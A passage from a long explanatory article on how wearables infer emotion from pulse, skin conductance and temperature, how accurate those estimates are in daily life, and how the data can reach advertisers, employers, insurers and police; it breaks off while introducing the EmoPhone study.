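# Emotion recognition from wearable sensors in advertising, nudging and surveillance: misuse risks and the problem of consent

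## What wearable sensors record, and who receives the data

Emotion recognition from wearable sensors uses software to infer how people feel from the heartbeat, sweat, skin temperature, movement and, more recently, voice recorded by a watch, ring or wristband. The resulting emotion estimate is a model's guess about a feeling, not a measurement of it. Most of the recording is passive sensing, which happens without any action by the wearer.

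*Wearable Affective Life-Log System for Understanding Emotion Dynamics in Daily Life* (2019) traces the use of skin conductance to measure emotional change back more than 125 years, though for most of that time the equipment was too cumbersome to use outside the laboratory. In 1997 the MIT researcher Rosalind Picard published *Affective Computing*, which gave a name to computing that relates to emotion, arises from it or deliberately influences it. She later co-founded Empatica, which makes research wristbands.

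### A day on one wrist

Google announced the Pixel Watch 5 on its blog in August 2026 (Shah, 2026, *Pixel Watch 5*). According to Google, the watch includes an optical heart rate sensor, an electrical sensor for skin conductance, a skin temperature sensor, an accelerometer and a microphone.

Suppose an office worker wears a smartwatch overnight. By breakfast it has recorded their heart rate and sleep stages. At ten the worker presents quarterly figures to a room of managers. The worker's pulse rises, their skin gets damper, and the watch registers what Google calls a Body Response, a sudden, rapid rise in the activity of the nerves behind the "fight or flight" reaction. About ten minutes later the watch shows an alert with a button for logging a mood, and the worker enters a mood and a cause. At three, a strong coffee sets off the same alert. Google's help page lists caffeine among the triggers,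 along with eating, a short walk, standing up quickly and the onset of illness.

By evening the Google Health app shows both alerts on a timeline beside the logged mood. Google also holds a copy and, according to its *FAQs on privacy* (2026), keeps stress data until the wearer deletes them or leaves the service. Some months ago the worker linked a sleep app to the account and joined the employer's wellness programme, so other organisations may also hold some of the day's data. The police could use a warrant to seek data from any of them.

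### What the sensors pick up

Most of these signals reflect activity in the autonomic nervous system, which regulates the heart, sweat glands and blood vessels without conscious control. Its sympathetic branch prepares the body for effort or danger, and its parasympathetic branch slows the body down for rest.

Photoplethysmography (PPG) measures the pulse. Small lamps on the back of a watch shine light into the skin, and a detector measures how much comes back. Blood absorbs the light, and each heartbeat pushes more blood into the wrist, so the returning light dips once per beat. Software times the dips to calculate heart rate and heart rate variability (HRV), which is how much the time between beats varies.

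There are several formulas for HRV. A common one, which Sakimura, Nagaya and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Term Variability in Physiological-Arousal Relationships for Robust Emotion Estimation*, computed along with others in a study of office workers at Toyota's research laboratory, is the root mean square of successive differences:

$$\text{RMSSD} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{i=1}^{N-1}(I_{i+1}-I_i)^2}$$

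Here $I_1, \dots, I_N$ are the intervals between beats in milliseconds. If four successive intervals last 800, 850, 790 and 830 milliseconds, the differences between them are 50, −60 and 40. The squares of these differences average about 2,567, and the square root of that is about 51 milliseconds. The pulse over these intervals is 73 beats a minute, but a perfectly regular heartbeat at the same rate would give a value of zero. The regularity is informative because the vagus, the main parasympathetic nerve to the heart, can change the heart's pace almost from one beat to the next. When stress or exercise weakens its influence, the intervals become more even and HRV falls.

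Electrodermal activity (EDA) is the change in the skin's electrical conductance caused by sweating, which the watch measures. Sweat is salty water, so damp skin conducts electricity better than dry skin. The sympathetic branch of the nervous system controls the sweat glands, which is why *A short review and primer on electrodermal activity in human computer interaction* (2016) recommends the signal for making inferences about that branch. Conductance also varies with the time of day. *What does electrodermal sensing reveal?* (McDuff and Thomson, 2024) reports on 10 million hours of recordings from almost 16,000 wearers of Google and Fitbit devices. Average conductance was highest near six in the morning and lowest near ten at night, with a smaller dip at ten in the morning and another peak at six in the evening. A single reading is therefore hard to interpret without the time of day.

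Skin temperature also responds to the same nerves. Sympathetic activity narrows the vessels near the surface, so less warm blood reaches the skin and the hands cool. A cold room has the same effect. In a second, four-week study that McDuff and Thomson describe, people with raised symptoms of depression or anxiety had higher skin conductance, skin temperature and heart rate than the others, although they did not move more. People who reported only high stress differed only in skin temperature. This casts doubt on inferring stress from sweat, though the study compared groups of people over weeks, not one person's more and less stressful hours.

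The accelerometer measures movement along three axes. Its main use in emotion estimation is to rule out pulse changes caused by physical activity, such as climbing stairs. Movement also adds noise to the other signals. Sakimura and colleagues fitted 24 employees with Empatica wristbands, which took 64 pulse readings a second (about 1.8 million in an eight-hour day), and used only stretches in which the wearer had kept still for 50 seconds. Even so, they lost almost half of the data to noise.

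Voice is a newer signal for wearables. Fear or excitement tightens the muscles of the larynx and quickens breathing, which changes the pitch, loudness and pace of speech. Companies now sell wearable microphones for purposes other than reading emotion. Gibson (2026), in *Privacy concerns intensify as AI turns wearables into personal assistants*, cites the analyst firm GlobalData's account of Amazon's Bee, a device worn on the wrist or lapel that captures conversations and turns them into reminders. Generating reminders is very different from estimating emotions, but Bee already captures the speech that an emotion model would need.

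### Arousal shows, valence mostly does not

Psychologists use the word "affect" for how a person feels at a given moment, and usually describe it on two scales. Valence runs from unpleasant to pleasant, and arousal from calm to activated. Sakimura and colleagues used these scales in an Apple Watch app that offered participants four starting points: "Happy" (pleasant, activated), "Nervous" (unpleasant, activated), "Sad" (unpleasant, calm) and "Relaxed" (pleasant, calm).

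Bodily signals track arousal better than valence, mostly because the sympathetic branch responds to a promotion much as it does to a threat. McDuff and Thomson note that good and bad stimuli both trigger the response that makes palms sweat. On Thanksgiving Day 2022, the wearers they studied had much higher skin conductance than on an ordinary Thursday or Saturday. The two researchers call the holiday both exciting and stressful, and acknowledge that food and a change of routine may account for part of the rise. The sensor data alone cannot distinguish between these explanations. Sakimura and colleagues modelled only arousal, because of its presumed link with autonomic activity.

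Context can help show whether a wearer's arousal is pleasant or unpleasant. During the 2023 Super Bowl, skin conductance among wearers from Kansas peaked at the winning field goal, the final whistle and the trophy award, while wearers from Pennsylvania, whose team lost, showed a flatter curve towards the end. An observer could tell from the curves alone which crowd was more worked up, but would need the score and the wearers' home state to tell which was happy. Similarly, the office worker's ten o'clock alert is ambiguous until someone compares it with a calendar, a location or the mood that the worker typed in. Self-reported mood is the most valuable item in the record for anyone building an emotion model, because it labels the signal. A company that holds body data together with a person's messages, diary or browsing is therefore much better able to guess valence than the hardware alone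 would suggest.

### Where the data go

The route usually looks like this:

sensor → phone → maker's cloud → connected apps → advertiser, employer, insurer or state

A watch usually passes its readings to an app on the phone, which copies them to the maker's servers. Some readings stay on the device, as spot scans of skin conductance now do on some older Fitbit models. The digital rights group EFF reviewed ten makers in July 2026 and found that only Apple offers end-to-end encryption, which prevents the maker from reading the stored data. Most of the others encrypt data in transit and in storage but can still read it.

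Data leave the cloud mostly because the wearer has connected another app or service. Bonnett (2026) points out in *Is Your Fitbit Air Health Data Secure?* that a linked nutrition app, sleep game or employer wellness portal may keep its own copy. The receiving company's privacy policy governs that copy and may allow its sale to advertisers or data brokers. US medical privacy law does not cover any of this data, because it applies to doctors, hospitals and insurers, not to makers of consumer gadgets.

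Google has excluded advertisers more explicitly than any other recipient. It has committed not to use Fitbit users' health and wellness data for Google Ads, and it keeps them separate from its advertising data. Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, traces the promise to the deal with regulators that accompanied Google's purchase of Fitbit in January 2021, and says it lasts at least ten years. The guaranteed period could therefore end in January 2031. The promise does not bind the sleep app, and Google does personalise some promotions for its own products according to how people use its health services and devices.

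Employers and insurers can offer devices through Google's enterprise programme. A wearer who joins may give the organisation access to data, and can later withdraw that access. Bonnett notes that wellness programmes can potentially receive regular activity summaries. *Privacy in consumer wearable technologies* (Doherty, Baldwin and colleagues, 2025) warns of the risk that insurers might use such data to raise premiums and employers might use it to screen candidates. EFF reports that many makers already share data for marketing or to influence insurance rates, though it does not say which makers.

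Governments can request the data by subpoena or warrant, and have done so. EFF reports several cases in which heart rate and step counts helped establish where somebody was. None of these cases relied on inferences about emotion. The surveillance company Penlink promotes wearables to police as an "overlooked source". The old Fitbit privacy policy, which covered accounts that closed in May 2026, explicitly mentioned search warrants, court orders and subpoenas, and promised to notify the wearer of such requests unless the law forbade it. Of the ten makers EFF covers, only Apple and Google publish reports on how often governments request data.

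Doherty and colleagues rated the privacy policies of 17 wearable makers on 24 criteria, with possible totals from 24 (lowest risk) to 72. Google scored best, with 33, so its watch is, if anything, a favorable example. Xiaomi scored worst, with 60, and 76% of the makers received a high-risk rating for transparency reporting. The ratings cover what companies write in their policies, which may differ from what they do.

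### How many people, and which products

Pew Research Center's *About 4 in 10 U.S. adults have a smartwatch* reports that 37% owned one in a February 2026 survey. Ownership is higher among younger adults, at 44% of those under 50 and 24% of those 65 and older, according to Pew Research Center's *Just under half of adults under 50 have a smartwatch*. Rock Health's *What’s your score?*, a December 2025 survey of 8,000 US adults, found that 46% owned a watch or ring that tracks them, up from 13% in 2015. Fierce Healthcare's *A look at wearable adoption trends and who's using 'smart' devices* gives separate figures from the same survey, 43% for smartwatches and 8% for smart rings. Rock Health surveyed people online, which may explain why its smartwatch figure is higher than Pew's.

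Continuous sensing depends as much on how long people wear the devices as on how many people own them. Rock Health found that 83% of owners wear theirs at least five days a week, and 59% wear theirs always or nearly always.

Several products already turn the signals into a statement about the wearer's state:

- **Body Response alerts** work on Google's recent watches and the Fitbit Sense series. Google feeds skin conductance, heart rate, HRV and skin temperature into a machine learning algorithm that flags possible stress.
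- **The Resilience score** in the Google Health app rates each day "Optimal", "Balanced" or "Low" from more than ten factors, including sleep and exercise. It needs only a device that sends heart rate, so it reaches cheap bands as well as watches.
- **Garmin's stress level** is older. Mozilla's *Garmin Vivosmart 4* (2019) describes a band that calculates it from the time between heartbeats and vibrates with a reminder to breathe when it gets too high.

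These scores indicate strain or activation rather than a specific emotion. Where a mood appears in Google's app, the wearer has entered it. Outsiders can rarely check the scoring because, according to the 2023 article *Use of Consumer Wearables in Health Research*, makers change their algorithms and seldom disclose them. Devices that claim to name emotions exist as prototypes. *This sticker reads emotions (even the ones you try to hide)* (DeGeurin, 2025) describes a stretchable skin patch from Penn State University that sends temperature, sweat and pulse data to a model, which then picks an emotion.

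### What counts as misuse

Misuse here means using an emotion estimate against the wearer's interests or in ways the wearer did not agree to. An insurer that raises a premium because of a stress score misuses the score even if the contract allows it. So does a wellness company that passes mood logs to a data broker without the wearer's agreement, even if no harm follows. The two kinds of misuse often occur together, partly because it is hard to get meaningful consent to continuous sensing.

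The definition does not mention accuracy, because an estimate can do damage whether or not it is right. Better models would reduce the harm from mistakes, but they would also make the estimates more useful to anyone who wants to exploit a feeling. Suppose the office worker's employer could see both of that day's alerts, though nothing in Google's published terms suggests that this happens by default. The employer would correctly learn from the ten o'clock alert that presenting to managers frightens the worker, and would wrongly conclude from the three o'clock alert that the afternoon's work was too much, when the worker had just drunk a coffee. Either conclusion could lead the employer to deny the worker a promotion.

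## How bodily signals are turned into an emotion estimate

Software turns the long stream of numbers from a wristband into an emotion estimate, which is usually one word or one score. It cuts the stream into windows, discards the noisy ones and summarizes each remaining window as a set of numbers called features. A classifier trained on examples with known answers then turns the features into the estimate.

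Manufacturers seldom explain how their devices do this, but Google's researchers have done so in some detail. *Passive Measurement of Autonomic Arousal in Real-World Settings* (Abdel-Ghaffar, Galatzer-Levy and colleagues, 2025) describes the Body Response algorithm as it first appeared on the Fitbit Sense 2, an older device related to the office worker's watch.

### Windows and noise

The start of an emotion isn't visible in a pulse trace, so designers have to decide how long a stretch of signal to analyze at a time. *Take it Personally* (Kunc, Kazienko and Saganowski, 2026), a study of intense emotions in daily life, used ten seconds. Sakimura and colleagues used the 50 seconds before each mood entry, and *Differentiating Physical and Psychological Stress Using Wearable Physiological Signals and Salivary Cortisol* (Kaya, Athanassopoulou and colleagues, 2026) used ten minutes. Body Response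 recalculates heart rate variability every minute from the last five minutes of heartbeats, and its classifier uses about half an hour of those values.

A short window of sensor data captures a brief reaction but contains few heartbeats. A longer window gives a steadier estimate but averages a fright with the calm before it. *The effectiveness of time domain and nonlinear heart rate variability metrics* reports that 30 seconds is enough to measure RMSSD, a heart rate variability metric, but this result is for electrocardiograms, which give a cleaner signal than an optical sensor on a moving wrist.

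Much of the raw signal is unusable. Body Response removes minutes in which the accelerometer suggests exercise. It also checks for water, because washing one's hands raises skin conductance much as sweating does. The sign of water is an unsteady reading from the watch's air pressure sensor while conductance rises. A loose strap causes false drops and spikes, so the algorithm discards any minute in which skin contact was missing for at least half the time, plus the next five minutes. In a week of ordinary life, the pulse signal was too noisy to measure heart rate variability in 38.9% of minutes.

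These filters affect which situations the remaining data cover. The ring maker Oura measures stress only when the wearer moves little or not at all, and Sakimura and colleagues asked for moods only after 50 seconds of stillness, which they say left strong emotions under-represented. A model built this way has much more data on people sitting at desks than on people who pace around during an argument.

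### Features, with a worked example

Suppose the sensor times five successive intervals between heartbeats at 800, 810, 790, 830 and 820 milliseconds. Their mean is 810. Heart rate in beats per minute is the number of milliseconds in a minute divided by the mean interval $\bar{I}$:

$$\text{HR} = \frac{60{,}000}{\bar{I}} = \frac{60{,}000}{810} \approx 74$$

The differences between neighbouring intervals are 10, −20, 40 and −10, so RMSSD, the square root of the average of their squares, is:

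$$\text{RMSSD} = \sqrt{\frac{100+400+1600+100}{4}} = \sqrt{550} \approx 23 \text{ ms}$$

Five intervals cover only about four seconds. A real system would use many more, but the arithmetic is the same. Noise matters because even one missed beat can greatly distort the results. If the sensor misses the beat between the third and fourth intervals, it records one interval of 1,620 milliseconds instead of 790 and 830. Heart rate then comes out at 59 beats per minute, and RMSSD rises to about 657 milliseconds.

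Heart rate and RMSSD mean little until the software compares them with the wearer's usual values. Body Response calculates the wearer's average over a week and expresses each reading as a z-score, the number of standard deviations it lies above or below that average. If a wearer's heart rate averages 66 beats per minute with a standard deviation of 8, and their RMSSD averages 35 milliseconds with a standard deviation of 12, readings of 74 and 23 give z-scores of +1 and −1, so the wearer is a little more activated than usual. For someone who averages 82 beats per minute and 17 milliseconds, with standard deviations of 8 and 6, the same readings give −1 and +1, so this person is calmer than usual.

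Heart rate and RMSSD are two features among many. Sakimura and colleagues computed 17, and an automatic selection procedure kept five: heart rate, average skin temperature, average movement, and the lowest and highest skin conductance. The procedure dropped RMSSD. Body Response starts from 14 signals, adds a z-scored copy of each and applies 206 summary calculations to each of the 28, such as the slope over the window or the number of peaks. It then keeps the 20 most informative features from each of four groups (heart rate, heart rate variability, skin conductance and skin temperature).

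Engineers can also skip this step and give a neural network the raw signal, hoping it will find better features by itself. So far, this has rarely improved results with the small datasets available. *FEEL* (Singh, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 kinds of model on 19 public datasets, and models using hand-made features performed best in 107 of 114 comparisons.

### One reading, several causes

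The first wearer's reading, 74 beats per minute with 23 milliseconds of variation between beats, could come from climbing stairs, since exertion speeds the heart and makes the beats more even. One flight may be too short for an exercise filter to detect. Fear in the minutes before a presentation could also explain the reading. Kaya and colleagues put six volunteers through hard cycling, a mock job interview with mental arithmetic, and quiet rest, on separate days. Average heart rate rose from 68 to 97 in the interview and to 176 on the bike, so it also passed through 97 during the cycling. A model that used only the wearable signals usually recognised the cycling but often misclassified the interview as rest. Adding salivary cortisol, a stress hormone that a watch cannot measure, greatly reduced that confusion. Cortisol peaked 40 to 60 minutes after the interview task began and barely changed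 after the cycling.

Pleasant events can raise arousal too, but *Attachment-Related Differences in Emotion Regulation in Adults* cites a meta-analysis by Behnke and colleagues in which positive emotions raised autonomic activity weakly, inconsistently or not at all. A system may therefore classify a wearer's delight at good news as stress, or fail to detect it.

Coffee is the least straightforward of the four. Oura and Google both list caffeine among the common triggers of a raised stress reading. Yet according to *How Long Is Long Enough?*, studies of moderate doses typically find that resting heart rate falls slightly or stays the same, while blood pressure rises. In *Caffeine on the mind*, a pilot study of men, resting heart rate fell from 77 to 72 beats per minute. Caffeine does add to the cardiovascular response to exertion and mental stress, so coffee could produce the example's numbers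 more easily during a demanding task than at rest. Heart rate is also only one input to a stress score, and caffeine may affect others because it mimics sympathetic activity.

More sensors would eventually sort out such cases if every emotion had its own bodily pattern, an idea that Hoemann, Khan and colleagues (2020) call the fingerprints hypothesis in *Context-aware experience sampling reveals the scale of variation in affective experience*. A meta-analysis by Siegel and colleagues could not confirm this hypothesis, according to *Psychophysiological Effects of Downregulating Negative Emotions*. Telling fear from delight therefore still depends on context, such as the worker's calendar or logged mood.

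### Labels: the stimulus or the wearer's word

A classifier learns from examples that are already labelled, and emotion labels are hard to obtain. The two main sources are the stimulus that researchers show people in a laboratory and the wearer's self-report. Of the 19 datasets in *FEEL*, ten use self-reports, eight use the stimulus or task, and one uses trained observers who watched people in digital job interviews.

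WESAD, a laboratory dataset published in 2018, uses stimulus labels. It contains recordings of 15 people reading neutral text, watching funny clips, taking a stress test and meditating. Everything recorded during the stress test was labelled "stress", and everything recorded during the clips was labelled "amusement". This method takes little effort and gives a label for every second.

Labelling data by session assumes that everyone reacted as intended. In Kaya and colleagues' study, one of the six volunteers rated the quiet rest session 6 out of 10 for stress and the mock interview only 4. Because the researchers assigned labels by session and elapsed time, this person's interview still went into the training data as psychological stress and the rest session as rest. Kunc and colleagues conclude that models trained on such labels often learn to recognise the stimulus instead of the person's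 experience. An advertiser or employer who bought such a model would get something that recognises situations like job interviews more than stress itself.

Google's researchers had a similar problem when they put 45 colleagues through a mock interview by video call, in front of a recorded panel that appeared to be live. Signs of arousal appeared in the calm period beforehand and well into the recovery, and began at varying points in between. The researchers therefore went through the signals by hand and labelled as "stress" the minutes that looked like an arousal response, whichever part of the test they fell in. Because these labels describe a bodily response, a model trained on them learns to detect the onset of arousal, and the name Body Response describes that more accurately than the word "stress".

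Self-reports come closer to the feeling, but they interrupt people. In the Google study, a phone app asked wearers five to seven times a day how stressed they had felt at a given time, on a scale from 1 to 5, and the researchers counted 3 and above as stress. Every night, a script also picked out rises in skin conductance and generated a survey asking the wearer whether each one was caused by heat or exertion, humidity, stress or something unknown. Kunc and colleagues asked more simply whether the person had felt an intense emotion a stated number of minutes ago.

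Both teams used an earlier model to choose some of the moments when they asked participants about their emotions. Kunc and colleagues report that this brought in over 37% more reports of emotion than random prompts would have. Emotions that don't show in the pulse will seldom trigger a prompt, but both teams also sent random prompts, which helps.

A model trained on self-reports learns to predict what the wearer would say, including the wearer's habits with the scale. Kunc and colleagues give the example of someone who rates finding five dollars in the street as 100% positive and later gives the same score to winning the lottery. *AnnoSense* (Singh, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) adds that people tire of answering and that labelling a feeling can change it. Earlier research reviewed in *Translating Emotions to Annotations* (Singh, Budhiraja and colleagues, 2025) found that self-reports are also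 harder to predict from bodily signals than labels set by the stimulus or by an observer. Developers who want a high score therefore have some reason to prefer stimulus or observer labels, even though these are less meaningful.

### Training and output

Training means adjusting the classifier until its outputs match the labels as well as possible. Google tried four types, including a neural network, and chose logistic regression, which did at least as well as the others and is easy to inspect. It multiplies each feature $x_i$ by a weight $w_i$, adds everything up with a constant $b$, and squeezes the sum into a probability between 0 and 1:

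$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(b + w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots)}}$$

With invented weights of 0.9 for the heart rate z-score and −0.6 for the RMSSD z-score, and a constant of −0.2, the first wearer's sum is −0.2 + 0.9 + 0.6 = 1.3, which gives a probability of about 0.79. The second wearer's sum is −1.7, which gives a probability of about 0.15, even though both wearers had a pulse of 74.

The watch then sends an alert only if the estimated probability reaches a chosen cut-off. A cut-off of 0.5 struck the best balance between false alarms and misses, but Google raised it to 0.72 after testing what wearers preferred, accepting that the watch would miss more real episodes. The algorithm also discards any episode shorter than three minutes and joins episodes less than five minutes apart. The 0.72 cut-off suits wearers who find false alarms annoying, but an employer looking for strained staff might choose a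 lower one, and the same watch would then flag many more people.

Because heart signals drop out so often, Google trained three models: one on skin conductance and temperature, one that adds heart rate, and one that adds heart rate variability as well. The watch uses the fullest model the available signals allow, so two alerts that look identical to the wearer may be based on different signals, even on the same day.

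Some researchers now give sensor data to a language model instead of building a classifier for the task. *BALMS* (2026), a benchmark for language models on mental health sensing, includes a prompt that gives the model a 48-year-old man's height, maximum heart rate and two weeks of step counts, calories, resting heart rates and sleep, with several days missing. The model has to rate his stress from 0 to 5. The prompt also includes the man's own mood rating, 3 out of 5, so the model could give a good answer without relying much on the sensor data.

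### Learning from unlabelled signals

Emotion labels are scarce, but unlabelled recordings accumulate whenever people wear their devices. Self-supervised pretraining uses these recordings to train a neural network on a task whose answers are already in the data, such as filling in a hidden part of a pulse recording. Thukral and Tanade (2026), in *Wavelet-Driven Masked Multiscale Reconstruction for PPG Foundation Models*, trained a network to reconstruct masked pulse signals, using about 17 million ten-second segments from some 32,000 smartwatch users. This training used roughly 47,000 hours of recordings and no mood labels.

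Kunc and colleagues used two other training tasks on about 2.2 million windows from 22 people. In one, the network predicts the later part of a window from the earlier part. In the other, the software makes two slightly distorted copies of a window, for instance by adding jitter, and the network learns to give the copies similar internal descriptions that differ from those of other windows. After pretraining, engineers add a small classifier on top and train it on a much smaller set of labelled examples. They can freeze the pretrained part or adjust it at the same time.

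The network learns from the puzzles what pulses look like, including how they change with movement and noise, but not what anybody was feeling. In the same study, the pretrained network distinguished activity from rest well, but it detected intense emotion no better than chance in people who were not in its training data. So a company with pulse recordings from millions of customers has a useful starting point, but it still doesn't know how those pulses relate to feelings.

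*AnyPPG* (2025) notes that some pretraining methods reward the network for telling different people's pulse signals apart. The pulse descriptions a network learns this way may also help to pick out one person in a supposedly anonymous collection.

### Models of one person

People's bodies and habits of self-report differ so much that many researchers fit the model to the individual. The simplest method trains a model only on one person's signals and self-reports. Another, fine-tuning, starts with a model trained on many people and adjusts it with a few labelled examples from the new wearer. A third uses one shared network for everybody but gives each person a separate final layer.

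Kunc and colleagues tested the first approach on 24 people who wore a smartwatch for four weeks. They trained each person's model on the first 30% of that person's days, a little over a week, used the next 20% for tuning and tested on the rest. They also tried models trained only on other people's data, and models trained on other people's data plus the wearer's early days. Only the models trained on the wearer alone consistently beat guessing, though not by much. Adding everyone else's data made the predictions worse, probably because the wearer's few examples were outnumbered.

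Personalisation can also do without labels. Simon and Chetouani (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Personalization with Foundation Models for Wearable Stress Detection*, store a description of every minute-long window from the wearer's past. When a new window arrives, the software finds the 16 most similar ones and condenses them into a short summary of how this person's body behaves in such moments. The summary sets two quantities, $\gamma$ and $\beta$, that rescale and shift the general model's internal description $f(x)$ of the new window:

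$$f'(x) = \gamma f(x) + \beta$$

On the 15 WESAD volunteers, this unlabelled history improved the estimate modestly, while using other people's recordings instead made it worse than no personalisation. Fine-tuning on about 40 labelled windows helped far more. That second gain may be overstated, because the 60-second windows start three seconds apart, so the model could have been tuned on near-copies of the windows that tested it. The experiment also took place in a laboratory, and its labels came from the stimuli.

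*Monitoring and Prediction of Mood in Elderly People during Daily Life Activities* (2026) cites one estimate that a mood model for one person needs at least 20 to 25 days of data, and another that predicting happiness with over 80% accuracy takes 40 to 60 days. Sakimura and colleagues found that models trained in winter did worse on the same people in early summer, and that the link between skin conductance and arousal changed most. They suggest updating the model about every five months, but this figure reflects the timing of their two recording periods and comes from only six people.

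These findings matter for misuse because they affect how much data companies have reason to collect. If personal data improve the estimate, advertisers, employers and even well-meaning health apps have a reason to record the same person for months, keep the old recordings and repeatedly ask how they feel. If pooled data from strangers were enough, an advertiser could instead buy a finished model and apply it to a few minutes of anybody's pulse. Running the model on the wearer's own device could keep the personal data there, but a long record would still be needed. Researchers have to pay for such records. Kunc and colleagues offered up to $150 for four weeks, with bonuses for answering the surveys. The office worker supplies the same material for free by wearing the watch and entering a mood whenever it shows an alert.

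## How accurate the estimates are in daily life

Emotion estimates from wearables do well in the laboratory but much worse in daily life. *Pulse-PPG* (2025) describes a neural network that was trained on pulse recordings from daily life and then tested on detecting stress in two datasets. It reached an F1 score of 0.88 on the WESAD volunteers, who took a stress test in a laboratory, but 0.54 on people in their daily lives, where a naive baseline scored 0.39.

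The F1 score runs from 0 to 1. It combines precision $P$, the share of a model's alarms that are right, with recall $R$, the share of real episodes that the model catches:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Advertisers, employers and police would use the estimates outside the laboratory, so the daily-life results matter most for judging misuse.

### A stress score and the wearers' own answers

The simplest test compares a watch's readings with its wearer's own reports. In *Associations Between Ecological Momentary Assessment and Passive Sensor Data in a Large Student Sample* (2025), Siepe, Tutunji and colleagues gave students in Dutch higher education a Garmin Vivosmart 4 for 85 days. Four times a day a phone app asked them to rate "I feel stressed right now" and "I feel tired right now" from 1 to 7, and each morning it asked how well they had slept. Of the 1,193 students in the initial dataset,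 the researchers dropped those with too few valid readings and analysed 781 for tiredness, 730 for stress and 709 for sleep.

The watch calculates a stress score from 0 to 100 every three minutes, using heart rate, heart rate variability and movement. The researchers averaged the scores over the half hour around each survey and tested whether they rose when a student felt more stressed than usual. They also compared tiredness with Garmin's "body battery", which estimates the wearer's remaining energy, and sleep quality with the hours of sleep the watch recorded.

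Students' sleep ratings agreed fairly well with the watch's recordings. When a student rated a night one point better, the watch had typically recorded about 20 more minutes of sleep. A rise of one standard deviation in the rating went with a rise of 0.26 standard deviations in recorded sleep. The corresponding figure for tiredness was −0.082, negative as expected, since a tired person should have a low battery score. For stress it was 0.026.

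A one-point rise in felt stress went with a rise of about half a point in Garmin's score. A student who moved from "not at all" stressed to "very much" would gain about three points out of 100, while the same student's score would typically be 23 points higher in the evening than in the morning, however they felt. For a substantial number of students, the estimated score fell slightly as felt stress rose. The result hardly changed across 15 ways of matching the scores to the surveys.

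These results come from a single device, released in 2018, whose score does not use skin conductance, and newer watches could do better. The students also reported little stress, 2.4 out of 7 on average, and the project had excluded applicants with moderate or severe depression, so there was less variation to detect than in the general population. Their stress was also measured with a single question, which is a crude measure.

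A more basic objection is that the watch and the question put to its wearer measure different things. TechRadar's *I'm a smartwatch expert* argues that Garmin's score measures physiological stress, that optical sensors cannot read mood, and that headlines about useless smartwatches therefore missed the point. Gizmodo's *New Study Finds Smartwatches Aren't That Good at Measuring Stress* quotes Garmin's website, which acknowledges that public speaking and running upstairs both make the heart race, but for very different reasons. In Leiden University's *Does your smartwatch say you're stressed?* (2025), Eiko Fried, one of the study's researchers, similarly says that a faster heartbeat can come from fear, excitement or sexual arousal.

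Laboratory evidence supports this objection. *Assessing Stress Level Scores Against Wearables-Driven Physiological Measurements* (Rosenbach, Itzkovitch and colleagues, 2025) tested the same Garmin model on 60 people who alternated between rest and mentally stressful tasks. The score differed clearly between the two conditions and correlated with heart rate and RMSSD from a chest strap. But it was only marginally useful for predicting how stressed people said they felt, and heart rate alone did better.

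Siepe and colleagues also cite a vaccination study with this watch, in which heart rate and stress scores stayed high for some time after the injection, even in people who reported no side effects. The score reflected a physical response rather than a feeling, and an employer or insurer who received it labelled "stress" could easily miss the difference.

Commercial design also distorts the scores, because a score tuned to keep customers happy is a poor record of a person's day. About 57% of the Garmin scores fell between 0 and 25, the range the company calls rest, with a spike at exactly 25. Siepe and colleagues speculate that Garmin wants to avoid telling people too often that they are stressed. Google made a comparable choice when it raised the cut-off for its alerts.

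### Strangers and familiar wearers

Garmin did not design its score to match self-reports, so a fairer test would train a model to match them. Kunc and colleagues did this with 24 people whose data had not been used to pretrain the network. They answered 3,066 questions in total about whether they had felt an intense emotion at a particular moment, and answered yes to 1,475.

In the leave-one-person-out test, Kunc and colleagues trained a model on 23 people and tested it on the remaining one, as if a new customer had just put on the watch. They scored the results with macro F1, which averages the F1 scores for "intense" and "not intense", so a model cannot do well by always giving the more common answer. Always giving that answer scored 0.43, random guessing scored 0.46, and the trained models scored between 0.45 and 0.48.

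Models trained only on data from the wearer's own early days did better, scoring 0.54 on later days, against 0.49 for guessing. The gain was statistically significant but small, and results varied widely between people. For 19 of the 24 people, the best model had trained on at least some of their own data.

To check whether bad sensors or a bad network explained such weak results, the researchers also tested the network on distinguishing moving from keeping still, using the same people's pulse recordings. It scored 0.88, against 0.49 for guessing. In a separate test with seven activities, including paced breathing, finger tapping and walking or running at three speeds, it scored 0.64, against 0.14 for guessing. The first test was easier than it looks because the researchers left out the ambiguous cases. Even so, what the network learned about movement carried over to people it had never seen,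 unlike what it learned about emotion.

The models might have done better with a different study design. They had only ten seconds of pulse data for each moment and no skin conductance or movement data. The test also included moments when the earlier model had triggered a prompt and the wearer answered no, which were labelled "not intense". The wearer's body probably showed signs of arousal at those moments, so they are harder to classify than an uneventful hour would be.

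### Why 77% accuracy can be close to chance

Sakimura and colleagues studied 24 office workers at Toyota's research laboratory, using a wristband that also measures skin conductance. They collected data during working hours from November 2023 to February 2024 and again from April to July 2024. Only six people had reported enough activated and enough calm moments in both periods for the main analysis. The researchers trained a separate model for each of the six on 90 labelled moments from one period and tested it on others, repeating this 100 times with different random samples.

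Within the first period, the models correctly labelled 77.1% of moments as high or low arousal, but their AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) was only 0.586. AUC is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen activated moment a higher score than a randomly chosen calm one. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, so these models put the two moments in the right order about 59 times out of 100.

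The two figures are compatible because most of the labels were calm, with employees at their desks mostly choosing "Relaxed". If 77 of 100 moments are calm, a program that ignores the sensors and labels every moment "calm" is 77% accurate. But it misses all 23 activated moments, and its AUC is 0.5 because it gives every moment the same score. AUC is the better guide for anyone who wants to know when a particular person is agitated, because a model can't raise it by always choosing the most common label.

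When the researchers applied the winter models to the same people's data from the second period, accuracy fell to 71.6% and AUC to 0.548. Retraining on the newer data raised AUC only to 0.568, and training on both periods gave 0.571. Updating the model therefore helps a little, but it still ranks moments poorly.

The within-period figures may be somewhat too high. Random sampling can put a test moment shortly after a training moment from the same morning, and Kunc and colleagues warn that such neighbouring samples can inflate results. On the other hand, the data contained few strong emotions, which could be easier to detect.

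### Larger datasets and the most favourable results

Small samples are a weakness of both these studies, but larger studies give similar numbers. For *EmoPhone*, Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) collected 53,139 self-reports from 282 students at a Korean university over three years, with about four weeks of recording each year. The students wore a Fitbit, and their phones recorded location, calls, app use and other behaviour, so the models had far more context than a wristband provides. The models predicted whether a student's stress, arousal, valence or sense of being disturbed was high or low.

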